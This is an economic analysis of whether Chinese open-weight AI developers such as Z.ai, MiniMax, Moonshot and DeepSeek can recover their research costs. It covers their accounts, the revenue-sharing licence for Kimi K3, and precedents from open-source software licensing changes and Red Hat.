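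## Can companies that train open-weight models recover the cost?

Companies that train open-weight models did not recover the cost in the first half of 2026. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers listed in Hong Kong, each spent many times more on research than they had left from sales after paying to serve their customers. Sales have grown very fast since then. Z.ai could soon cover its present research budget if its margin improves, but that budget will probably keep growing because rivals keep releasing better models.

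### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

The unaudited figures below come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* and MiniMax's announcement of the same title.

| January to June 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB 954 million | $116.6 million |
| Gross profit | RMB 252 million | $20.8 million |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | RMB 2,131 million | $296.9 million |
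| Research divided by gross profit | 8.5 | 14.3 |
| The same ratio a year earlier | 16.7 | 33.7 |

Z.ai and MiniMax both cut their ratio of research spending to gross profit by about half or more in a year, but the gap between the two amounts widened. Z.ai's research spending exceeded its gross profit by RMB 1.5 billion in the first half of 2025 and by RMB 1.9 billion a year later. At MiniMax, the gap grew from $121 million to $276 million, mainly because the company spent more on cloud computing for training.

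Z.ai and MiniMax don't separate revenue from open and closed models, so their accounts don't show how much any single open model earned. Z.ai publishes the weights of its main GLM models, including GLM-5.3, which many other hosts now sell. MiniMax released its video model H3 with open weights shortly after June. It did the same in October with M3.1 Flash, which has 428 billion weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). MiniMax calls H3 open-weight in its half-year review but doesn't say that M3, its main new model in those months, is open-weight.

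### How much revenue they would need

To cover its research budget, a developer needs revenue equal to that budget divided by its gross margin. For Z.ai that is RMB 2,131 million divided by 26.4%, or about RMB 8.1 billion every six months. For MiniMax it is $296.9 million divided by 17.9%, or about $1.7 billion. Both companies must also pay for sales staff and administration, which would raise MiniMax's figure to about $2 billion.

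The table converts these amounts to dollars a year and shows how much less the two companies would need with better margins. The last row gives their annualised revenue in August, from 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026).

| Annual revenue needed to cover research | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| At the first half's margin | $2.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| At a 40% margin | $1.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
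| At a 60% margin | $1.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Annualised revenue in August | $1.6 billion | over $0.8 billion |

At August's sales, Z.ai would need a gross margin of about 40% to pay for research at the first half's rate, and MiniMax would need about 74%. Z.ai is therefore much closer to covering its research than it appears from its half-year accounts, because one month at $1.6 billion a year brings in $133 million, nearly as much as its sales for the whole first half.

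Z.ai and MiniMax haven't made clear what "ARR" means in their annualised figures. 晚点LatePost points out that it can mean annual recurring revenue, which traditionally counts subscriptions, or annual run rate, which scales all of a company's recent sales up to a full year. A run rate based on API sales can fall quickly, because a customer that finds a cheaper model can stop buying the same day.

Growth helps developers recover the cost of training because they don't have to train another model for each new customer. Z.ai says that each yuan it spent on computing, including both training and serving, brought in about 14 times as much API revenue as a year earlier. Its API revenue rose 28-fold, so its spending on computing must have roughly doubled.

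But when margins are low, sales growth is slow to cover research costs. Each extra $100 of sales leaves Z.ai with $26 for research and MiniMax with $18. Research spending is also growing, by 34% in a year at Z.ai and 139% at MiniMax. If gross profit and research spending both kept growing at last year's rates, gross profit would catch up in about three years at each company. By then, MiniMax would be spending about $4.4 billion on research every six months, almost 15 times what it spends now. Investors seem very unlikely to fund the losses until then, so MiniMax will probably have to slow its research spending at some point, whether or not its rivals do.

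MiniMax can afford its losses for now. It had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, more than at the start of the year, because it raised money from investors and banks. If it kept losing $293 million every six months, its adjusted loss for the first half, that would last a little over two years.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot hasn't published accounts. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, according to 晚点LatePost. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that it reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June. Moonshot then released Kimi K3. By August the figure was over $1 billion, and the company was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year, according to *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

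Moonshot's sales of K3, which has open weights, are the best evidence that a developer can sell a great deal of a model it also gives away. More than 70% of Moonshot's revenue in June came from its API, according to *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026). But Moonshot may still earn far too little to cover its research. If it had Z.ai's gross margin, $1 billion in annual revenue would leave about $264 million in gross profit. Z.ai spends over $630 million a year on research, and Moonshot trains some of the largest open models in the world.

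DeepSeek is also private, and its figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* (2026) put the company's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at RMB 475 million, or $70.7 million. 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* (2026) reported a gross margin of 82.9% on API sales and 44.6% overall.

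The free chatbot, which has no advertising and earns nothing, probably explains most of the difference between the two margins. Nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API. Assuming all of it does, serving API customers cost about RMB 81 million, and DeepSeek's other direct costs were about RMB 182 million. DeepSeek therefore seems to spend more than twice as much on chatbot users as on API customers.

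DeepSeek's API margin of 82.9% is surprisingly high for a company whose rivals can download its model. It earned that margin before the August price rise, when it still charged less for V4 Pro than any other host. If the figure is right, DeepSeek could serve the model much more cheaply than other hosts could. It then raised prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their previous level, and its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that customers hadn't left. If costs stayed the same, even the smallest of those increases would raise the API margin to about 93%.

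DeepSeek still doesn't come close to paying for its own growth. In those seven months, it made a gross profit of about RMB 212 million and spent about RMB 11 billion on renting servers and buying chips. Its reported net loss of RMB 715 million is misleading because it must leave out most of that spending. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years a company uses it. If RMB 10 billion of the spending went on chips that last five years, they would add RMB 2 billion a year to DeepSeek's costs.

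By September, DeepSeek's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Even at the new margin, that would pay for only about a third of its computing at the rate it was spending earlier in the year. Liang doesn't seem to be in a hurry to close the gap. He told investors that increasing revenue wasn't a priority, and DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing to train new models, according to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. In October, TechNode relayed a report that DeepSeek had raised $15 billion. That would pay for about five years of computing at the earlier rate, so DeepSeek could operate for years without its models paying for themselves.

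### How much of the loss comes from openness

Closed developers also lose money, but Anthropic loses far less relative to its revenue than Z.ai or MiniMax. 张 reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its operating loss for the first nine months was $1.26 billion, about 11% of that quarter's revenue. Z.ai lost more than twice its revenue in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax lost about three times its revenue.

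In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. MiniMax's first-half revenue was only 0.36 times its direct costs and research spending, even excluding all employee pay from those costs.

Much of this difference must be due to size. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about 80 times Z.ai's revenue over six months. Z.ai's six-month research budget of $317 million would be a small expense for Anthropic, but Z.ai can't compete if it spends only in proportion to its sales. Chinese developers also charge less and have more trouble getting good chips.

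If keeping its weights private had let Z.ai charge twice as much for its API without losing any customers, its gross profit would still have covered only about half of its research spending, by a rough estimate. API revenue would have been RMB 1,650 million instead of RMB 825 million, with the same direct costs of RMB 622 million. This would have raised gross profit for the whole company from RMB 252 million to about RMB 1,077 million.

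That is a generous assumption, since some customers would surely have left. So openness may have cost Z.ai a lot of money, but it isn't the main reason for the loss. A closed developer of the same size with the same research budget would also have needed investors.

DeepSeek's API margin is further evidence that developers can earn good margins on open-weight models. It was higher than the 63% that Anthropic expects across its business for 2026, although Anthropic's figure covers more than API sales. The harder problem for open-weight developers is selling enough at a good margin while other companies sell the same model.

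### How developers earn from a model they give away

The developer's simplest advantage is being first. It can prepare its servers before anyone else has seen the model, so it can serve customers on launch day. For a time it may be the only seller, as Z.ai was with GLM-5.3 on OpenRouter, and some early customers stay out of habit after cheaper hosts appear.

A developer can make this period longer by delaying the release of the weights. Suppose customers spend $30 million a month on a model for three months before something better replaces it. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, it gets 40% of the sales at a 50% gross margin, for a gross profit of $18 million. If it waits a month, it makes $24 million from all of the first month's sales at an 80% margin, then $12 million over the last two months. The delay doubles its gross profit to $36 million. But if the delay also halved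 the developer's sales in all three months, because fewer people tried the model or built on it, its gross profit would fall back to $18 million.

Companies that delay publishing a model's weights have so far waited between days and months. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within about ten days of unveiling the model. It has been releasing a new model about every three months, so ten days is roughly a tenth of the time each model is the newest Kimi. Meta waited about six months to publish a version of Muse Spark, and by then it was selling a better closed model, so a delay that long is close to keeping the best model closed.

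Developers can also delay releasing weights for safety reasons. Z.ai says it has outside security teams test each model before it publishes the weights, since a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Safety and commercial motives both lead to delays, so you can't tell from the length of a delay which one mattered more.

Coding subscriptions are a third source of income. Z.ai sells its GLM Coding Plan in several tiers, including one for teams, and MiniMax sells a similar Token Plan. Subscribers pay for a working service, so they are less likely to compare token prices every week. Z.ai also makes its own coding tool, ZCode, so it can improve the model and the tool together, as Cursor does.

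A subscription plan can lose money if too many of its subscribers are heavy users. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $30 a month, and 80 of them use $10 of computing while the other 20 use $80. The plan brings in $3,000 and costs $2,400, a gross margin of 20%. If ten of the light users become heavy users, the cost rises to $3,100 and the plan loses money. Agents make this more likely, because a subscriber can leave one running overnight. This may be one reason Z.ai raised its subscription prices as well as its API prices in 2026.

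MiniMax also sells finished products, such as the video service Hailuo AI. These brought in $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, or 37% of its revenue. In this business MiniMax is an application builder that owns its model, and publishing the weights of H3 gives competitors the model but not Hailuo's customers. Revenue from these products doubled in a year, while revenue from its API and other business services rose eightfold. MiniMax is therefore becoming more dependent on services that other hosts can copy.

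### Z.ai's shift from installations to API sales

Private installations used to be Z.ai's main business. A bank or government department that can't send its data to an outside service pays Z.ai to install and adapt a model on its own machines. Because the customer pays for this work as well as the model, free weights reduce Z.ai's income less than they would if it sold only the model.

The gross profit figures in the table are calculated from Z.ai's total and its API margin.

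| January to June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API revenue | RMB 29 million | RMB 825 million |
| Installation revenue | RMB 162 million | RMB 129 million |
| API gross profit | about zero | RMB 203 million |
| Installation gross profit | RMB 96 million | RMB 49 million |

Installations fell from 85% of Z.ai's revenue to 13.5%, mostly because API sales rose. Installation revenue itself fell by only a fifth. Z.ai says it chose to scale back sales of software licences for customers' own machines and be more selective about projects.

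Z.ai's API margin improved by 25 percentage points in a year, yet the whole company's gross margin fell from 50% to 26%. This happened because the API became a much larger part of the business while still earning less per yuan of sales than installations did, and because the margin on installations fell from about 59% to 38%.

The shift to API sales looks sensible on balance, because they can grow without sending engineers to every new customer, and total gross profit more than doubled. But Z.ai gave up some of the business least exposed to competition from free weights, and it now depends on API sales, which are the most exposed. It has to keep releasing models good enough that customers come to Z.ai first.

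Mistral, the best-known European developer, published the weights of Mistral Small 3.1 in March 2025. Two months later it kept the weights of the larger Mistral Medium 3 private but let business customers run the model on their own machines. Customers can try the small model for free but have to pay Mistral for the better one, so Mistral can charge for a model as well as for its engineers' time.

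Publishing one model to attract customers for a closed one works only while the closed model is clearly better. The free model has to be good enough for customers to build on, but not so good that they have no reason to pay for the upgrade. Other companies' free models also limit how much the developer can charge, whichever of its own models it publishes. Moonshot has instead published its best model, K3, under a licence with revenue-sharing terms for large hosts.

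### Does giving the model away bring in enough?

Z.ai argues that publishing weights is in effect "not a cost item", because wide distribution gives its models real tasks to learn from. Developers also hope that releasing weights will attract paying users and let other companies run the models for people the developers can't serve themselves.

Z.ai's platform had 7.4 million registered users by the end of August, up 144% since January, and the number of people paying on a given day had risen sevenfold. But the accounts don't show how many users came because the weights were public. A better model or a lower price could also have attracted them.

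One of Z.ai's tests suggests that developers will use an unknown model in huge numbers without published weights, if it works well and is easy to reach. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai put the model on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode under the name Ox-Alpha, without revealing who had made it. Within a week it was the most-used model on both, and it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Test models are often free, so this doesn't show that people would have paid for it.

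Open weights might also save money on advertising. MiniMax spent $27 million on sales and distribution in the first half of 2026, 18% less than a year earlier, while its revenue almost quadrupled. The company credits a strategy of organic growth. Free models may well have helped, especially abroad, where MiniMax earns 61% of its revenue. But even if publishing weights had saved it $54 million, twice what it spent on sales and distribution, that would have covered only 18% of its research spending.

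The feedback argument is incomplete because when customers use GLM-5.3 through another host, that host receives their requests and Z.ai learns nothing from them directly. Z.ai gets useful records mainly from its own API and subscriptions, and it could collect those with a closed model too. Outsiders do help in other ways, such as finding faults, improving serving software or publishing what they learn from adapting the model, but competitors can also use most of this work.

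Still, feedback can be very valuable when the developer receives it. GLM-5.3 has the same design and number of weights as GLM-5.2. Z.ai spent a month on further post-training with long, realistic tasks, and says the new model completed over 50% more of the work in the company's own coding test. A developer that can get several good releases out of one base model can spread the cost of the original training over more sales. Others with the weights can try the same, as Cursor did with Kimi, but they have to collect their own tasks first.

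Other companies' computing capacity is most valuable to a developer that has run out of its own, as Moonshot had after K3's launch. Moonshot loses nothing at first if the people it turned away use K3 through another host. But once Moonshot has enough chips, it has to win those people back from a host that already has their account and payment details.

DeepSeek faces a similar trade-off. Liang told investors that in internal tests, its smaller models ran well on gaming graphics chips and could handle most everyday tasks. If people ran these models at home, DeepSeek could use more of its own computing power for training. But those users would pay DeepSeek nothing, and training is the part of its business that most needs money.

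## Can a licence give developers back their pricing power?

A restrictive licence can give a developer some pricing power, though probably only while its model is better than the freer ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 on terms that require almost any company selling access to the model to sign a contract first. Amazon has since reportedly agreed to share revenue with Moonshot. Between 2018 and 2024, four software companies similarly changed their licences to stop cloud companies from selling their software without paying them.

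### Four software companies that changed their licences

In October 2018, MongoDB moved its database to a licence it had written itself. The licence let cloud companies sell MongoDB as a service only if they published the code of everything they used to run the service, including their monitoring and backup software. No big cloud company was likely to do that. In January 2019, Amazon launched DocumentDB, which accepts the same commands as an older version of MongoDB but runs on Amazon's own code. MongoDB kept its new licence, and its annual revenue grew from $267 million in the fiscal year of the change to $2.0 billion six years later. Most of that came from Atlas, its own cloud service.

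Elastic makes the search software Elasticsearch. In early 2021 it replaced the software's permissive licence with a choice of two restrictive ones, MongoDB's and its own, the latter of which bars companies from selling the software as a managed service. Amazon responded with a fork, a separate version developed from the same code, which it based on the last permissively licensed release and called OpenSearch. In 2024 Elastic made its code open source again by adding a third choice, the AGPL, which lets anyone host the software but requires them to publish their changes. By then Amazon was committed to OpenSearch, and it did not return to Elasticsearch.

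HashiCorp's best-known product, Terraform, sets up servers from written instructions. In August 2023, HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence to bar other companies from using new versions in competing products, although each version becomes open source after four years. Resistance came mostly from smaller companies whose products depended on Terraform. They created a fork called OpenTofu, which the non-profit Linux Foundation now hosts. The restrictive licence was still in place when IBM bought HashiCorp for $6.4 billion in February 2025.

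Redis makes a database that keeps data in memory for fast access. From March 2024, cloud companies needed an agreement with Redis to sell new versions of it. About a week later, Amazon, Google and Oracle backed a fork called Valkey, which Amazon later offered for 20–33% less than its Redis service. Microsoft stayed with Redis and built a new service on its commercial software. Redis added the AGPL as a licence option in May 2025.

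The growth rates below come from the companies' financial reports. Redis is private and doesn't publish accounts.

| Company | Revenue growth in the fiscal year of the change | Growth in the next year | Open-source licence restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | 61% | 58% | No |
| Elastic | 42% | 42% | Yes, in 2024 |
| HashiCorp | 23% | 17% (first nine months) | Not before IBM bought it |
| Redis | – | – | Yes, in 2025 |

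None of the three public companies grew faster after changing its licence, though we can't tell from the figures whether they would have grown more slowly without the change. MongoDB did best, and it was the only one whose rival had to imitate the product instead of copying the code. Its old licence was the AGPL, which big cloud companies tend to avoid, so Amazon had little interest in forking the code. Even so, MongoDB lost $129 million in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

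### The Kimi K3 licence, clause by clause

Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 came under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost any use, with one added condition about displaying the model's name. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K3's licence no longer uses the MIT name and that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" rather than open source. The licence that Moonshot AI published with K3 lets anyone use, change and sell the model for free, subject to five clauses:

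1. Anyone who passes on the model must include the copyright notice and the licence, and users must obey the law.
2. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if two things are true. It or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving customers access to a language model they can control, for example through an API. And the whole group's revenue has passed $20 million in any twelve months in a row.
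3. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
4. The conditions in clauses 2 and 3 don't apply to internal use, or to anyone who gets K3 from Moonshot or a host it has certified.
5. Moonshot gives no warranty, including on whether the model infringes other people's rights.

Clause 2 excludes finished products that contain a model, and routers that only pass requests to other companies' hosts. The table shows how the licence would treat some typical users.

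| User of K3 | Needs an agreement? | Must display the name? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank that runs it only for its own staff | No | No |
| A new host with $5 million in annual revenue | No | No |
| Amazon, selling access to its own copy | Yes | If the service passes the limits in clause 3 |
| A writing assistant with $30 million in monthly revenue, running its own copy | No | Yes |
| The same assistant, buying from a certified host | No | No |

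The $20 million threshold applies to all of a group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3, so Amazon would need an agreement to sell any amount of K3. The hosting clause also restricts more than hosting. If Cursor had built Composer on K3 while it was independent, it wouldn't have needed an agreement, because it sold a finished product. Now it belongs to SpaceX, which sells access to Grok through an API, so it would need an agreement or a certified host.

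The licence also covers derivative models, so a host that trains a version of K3 for one customer has to follow the same rules. This matters because Baseten and Fireworks say nearly all their tokens come from custom models.

Sacra's *Moonshot AI* says Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, which would cost between $2 million and $6 million a year at the B300 rents quoted earlier. A host small enough to escape the clause, with less than $20 million in revenue, could pay that, although a commenter on Moonshot AI's download page complained that no such company could afford the hardware. But the host would have to sign an agreement as soon as it grew, so it couldn't take much business from the big hosts. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

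### How a revenue share changes the price war

Without a licence fee, two hosts that can each serve a model for $0.80 per million tokens compete until the price is $0.80, and the developer gets nothing. If each host owes the developer 30% of its revenue, it keeps only 70% of the price, so the lowest price it can afford is:

0.80 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = $1.14

The hosts still make no profit, but the developer now collects $0.34 per million tokens. Because it owes no fee on its own sales, it can charge $1.13, undercut every host and keep $0.33 if its serving cost is the same as theirs. This solves the earlier problem that any host could undercut a developer trying to recover its training costs.

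Moonshot might earn as much from each dollar of a host's sales as from each dollar of its own. A 30% share would give it $30 from every $100 of K3 that Amazon sold, without paying for any chips. If Moonshot had Z.ai's gross margin, $100 of its own sales would leave it with $26. But hosts would have to sell about $2.1 billion of K3 a year for the 30% share to cover a research budget the size of Z.ai's.

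Hosts have good reason to resist such a large share. If prices stayed the same, a host's 50% gross margin would fall to 20%, and the host would have to charge two and a half times as much to restore it. It could more easily encourage customers to use a model with no licence fee.

### K3's prices

Seven hosts offered K3 on OpenRouter when the weights came out on 27 July, and Willison found that most of them charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. DeepInfra's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* lists the model at $2.85 and $14.25, only 5% less. By contrast, within about three months the cheapest host of GLM-5.3 was charging 68% less than Z.ai for output tokens.

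Commenters on the download page credit the licence for hosts matching Moonshot's price on K3, since rivals need Moonshot's permission to compete with it. They may be right, but matching prices are weak evidence. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro also matched the developer's price, although they needed no permission from DeepSeek and owed it no fees. K3's size may also explain its prices, because it is nearly four times as large as GLM-5.3 and fewer hosts can run it cheaply.

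A percentage fee doesn't stop hosts from undercutting each other either. At a 30% share, a host that cuts its price from $15 to $10 per million output tokens owes Moonshot $3 instead of $4.50. The host keeps $7, so it still makes money if serving K3 costs less than that. Moonshot could discourage such cuts by setting a minimum price or charging a fixed fee per token, but its agreements with hosts are private, so outsiders can't tell whether it does either.

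### The talks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a 26 August Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*. The figure was an opening demand, and TMTPost's *免费的代价* says people in the industry had expected at most 20%. Some smaller cloud platforms had already signed, as had Chinasoft, a Chinese IT services company that didn't disclose its revenue share.

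The cloud companies and Moonshot still had to agree on how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot could see, and how to audit the token count. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the company counting the tokens would also pay for them. If Moonshot asked for detailed records to check the count, customers might worry about a Chinese company seeing their requests.

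TMTPost explains why a big cloud company's K3 revenue is hard to define. A specialist host sells tokens at a listed price, but an Amazon customer may sign a yearly contract for tens of millions of dollars that covers storage, databases and several models at a discount. For example, a customer might pay $40 million for a contract that would cost $50 million at list prices, including $5 million for K3. Moonshot's 30% is $1.5 million if K3 counts at list price, but $1.2 million if K3 gets the same percentage discount as everything else. Amazon could also assign $4 million of the $10 million discount to K3, which would leave Moonshot with only $300,000.

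Amazon's Bedrock service added K3 on 21 September. 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* that revenue sharing had begun with this launch, and that Alibaba's cloud had made a similar arrangement. 吕 gave no percentage, but wrote that Moonshot was working on agreements with several other foreign cloud companies. In late November, Sacra still treated deals with the biggest American cloud companies as unconfirmed. Amazon very likely has some agreement with Moonshot, since the licence requires one to offer K3 on Bedrock, but Moonshot may have settled for much less than 30%.

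Amazon was already selling a Kimi model without needing such an agreement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) lists Kimi K2.5 among February's additions. If Amazon now pays for K3, Moonshot has earned money under the new licence that it didn't earn under the old one.

Microsoft offers K3 without hosting it. Three days after the weights came out, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's customers could use the model through Fireworks. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* listing calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and says that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. A cautious company would find this less attractive than a model Microsoft runs itself, so Moonshot still has something to gain from a direct deal with Microsoft.

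Databricks hosts K3 on its own platform in the United States. Its terms for Kimi models forbid customers from using the models or their output to build a competing model, a restriction that isn't in Moonshot's public licence. Whether or not Moonshot asked for this restriction, a customer who gets K3 from a host can have fewer rights than one who downloads it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the weights would follow on 4 November "under an open license". People have described K3 in similar terms, so the phrase doesn't settle whether big hosts still need an agreement. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) confirmed the release and said companies could run the model independently, but gave no licence terms.

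The release did keep another protection that K3 had, a delay before other companies could sell the model. Moonshot was the only seller of K3 for 11 days and of K3.1 Pro for about 12, and it didn't need a court to enforce the delay, as it would with a licence.

### Stricter and freer licences

Other Chinese developers have also started to restrict their best models.

| Model | Main commercial terms |
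|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Written permission for any commercial use |
| MiniMax M3 | A limit of $20 million in annual revenue from the product that uses it; smaller users must notify MiniMax and display the model's name |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion weights | Restrictions on commercial use |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, 27 billion weights | Apache licence, free for any use |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | MIT licence, free for any use |

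Old Zhang's AI Learning notes in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* that MiniMax calls M2.7's licence "MIT-style" even though it bans unapproved commercial use. MiniMax then loosened its terms. TMTPost says M3's licence lets small companies use the model commercially and counts only revenue from the product that uses M3 towards its revenue limit. A large retailer could therefore add M3 to a small paid product without reaching the limit. Alibaba, like Moonshot, wants revenue-sharing deals with major users of its new model, according to The Jerusalem Post.

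A developer's choice of licence probably depends more on its computing capacity than on where its revenue comes from, because a developer that has to turn customers away has more to gain from taking a share of what hosts earn. TMTPost suggests that the choice depends on revenue. In its account, Z.ai earns most of its money from its own API, so it can publish a model like GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence and hope that people who try it elsewhere will become customers, while Moonshot relies on other companies' machines and so has to charge them. But Moonshot also gets more than 70% of its revenue from its API.

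A developer can sometimes raise prices without a restrictive licence, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. But DeepSeek earns nothing when customers go to another host.

### Would a court enforce these terms?

A copyright licence has force because copying the work without permission would otherwise be illegal. RedMonk points out that it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, a host that copies K3 without permission may not have infringed copyright.

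American copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone doesn't earn copyright, so a telephone company couldn't stop a publisher from copying the listings in its phone book. A host could argue that weights aren't protected either, because a training run costs a great deal but no person writes the numbers. Moonshot could answer that its staff chose the data, the design and the training method, and that those choices shaped the result.

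Copyright in the code that comes with the model is much clearer, but it wouldn't help Moonshot much because hosts can run K3 on free serving software such as vLLM and SGLang.

Moonshot could also argue that the licence is a contract. But a contract generally binds only people who accept it, and a host that got the weights from someone else could say it never accepted the licence. The licence doesn't specify which country's law applies or which court would hear a dispute, so Moonshot would probably have to sue wherever the host does business.

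A large company may still prefer to sign an agreement with Moonshot. Amazon stands to lose far more from a lawsuit over a model that thousands of its customers use than from giving up a modest share of the revenue from K3. It may also want help from Moonshot's engineers and early access to the next model. A small host in a country where Moonshot is unlikely to sue benefits more from the legal uncertainty.

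### A contract with a Chinese company

Moonshot's revenue-sharing agreement makes K3 easier for the US government to block. Interconnected explains that an American host could previously download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, argues that courts might treat such a download as an exempt transfer of information. A contract to share revenue, however, is plainly a business transaction, and the Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries. If the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list, a host also could not lawfully keep paying it.

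Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist, The Jerusalem Post reports. American officials accuse Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable to help create K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation. If these accusations led to a lawsuit against a host, the licence would not protect the host, because Moonshot does not promise that K3 respects other people's rights.

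A host that invests in at least 64 chips to serve K3 therefore has to consider whether its contract with Moonshot will last. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 carry less of this risk because a host doesn't need a contract with either developer. American hosts might reasonably ask Moonshot to take a smaller share to compensate for the risk.

### Freer models limit the fee

Even if every court enforced the licence, free models would limit K3's price just as they limit a closed model's. Suppose a free model does a job for $0.30, K3 costs $0.50 to serve because it is bigger, and the buyer thinks K3's work is worth $1.00 more. The buyer will pay up to $1.30 for K3, which leaves $0.80 for Moonshot and the host to share. If a new free model does the job for the same $0.30 and the buyer thinks K3's work is worth only $0.10 more, the buyer will pay at most $0.40 for K3, which is less than it costs to serve.

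K3's lead was short. By late November, Sacra reported that newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had overtaken K3's July scores. K3.1 Pro put Moonshot back ahead of the other open-weight developers, but Moonshot had to pay for more training. The licence can help a developer earn more during the few months when its model leads, but it can't prolong that lead.

### Forks of software and forks of weights

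Software users can keep a fork current because they can divide the work into small pieces. When an engineer at Amazon fixes a bug in Valkey, engineers at Google and Oracle can read the change, test it and add it to their own copies the same day. Most users would have to employ some of these engineers anyway. A database also ages slowly, so the last free version of Redis was still a good product when Valkey forked from it.

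If K3 makes mistakes in tax calculations, an engineer can't find the faulty weights and correct them by hand. Someone has to collect examples, rent chips, train the model again and check that it hasn't become worse at something else. If two companies separately train K3 on tax and medicine, they can't reliably combine their improvements the way two programmers can usually combine changes to different files. A fork of the weights also becomes outdated quickly. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further post-training, so a group that wanted to keep its own K3 level with Moonshot's would have had to pay for comparable training within about three months.

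K3's licence also covers derivative models, so a fork of K3 wouldn't free a host from paying. A group that wanted to avoid paying would have to start from an older Kimi without the hosting clause, such as K2.5, and train it until it matched K3. Cursor did something like this, but it had billions of dollars in revenue and only needed the model to be good at coding.

Moonshot therefore faces less risk from forks than Redis did, but more from substitutes. A company that switches from Redis to a completely different database may have to rewrite much of its software, which is why cloud companies created Valkey. A company that switches from K3 to GLM-5.3 has to adjust its prompts and test its tools, and GLM-5.3's developer has already paid to train the model.

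Competitors could also train their own models on K3's answers, a practice known as distillation. Moonshot's public licence doesn't forbid this, although Databricks' terms do. RedMonk describes distillation as a legal grey area in which developers usually rely on their terms of service rather than on copyright. To enforce a ban on everyone, Moonshot would have to detect the copying, prove it and find a court willing to act. Its American accusers would have to do much the same against Moonshot.

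## What Red Hat, Hadoop and cloud computing show

Red Hat made steady profits from free software, and people who think free models can support a lasting business often cite it. Sceptics can cite Cloudera and Hortonworks, which built their businesses on the free program Hadoop and lost money in every year they were on the stock market. Cloud computing is a third precedent: Amazon has cut its cloud prices more than 100 times and still earns a large profit. Red Hat and Amazon are useful precedents for companies that host open models, but they make hosting look more promising than it is. None of the three cases gives the developers who pay for training much reason for optimism.

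### What a Red Hat subscription bought

Linux is a free operating system that programmers at many companies maintain together. Red Hat tested and packaged a version for businesses, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and sold it by subscription. Subscribers got technical support, security fixes and upgrades. Red Hat also worked with hardware makers and software companies such as Oracle and SAP to certify that their products ran on it. It promised to defend customers against claims that the software infringed someone else's intellectual property.

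According to Red Hat's *Annual Report Fiscal 2019* (2019), anyone could copy the company's software for free, but they couldn't call the copy "Red Hat", and the main way to get updates was to keep paying for a subscription. Customers also agreed to buy a subscription for every copy they ran. Without that rule, a bank with 1,000 servers could subscribe for 50 of them and copy the updates to the other 950. At $800 per server per year, it would pay $40,000 a year instead of $800,000.

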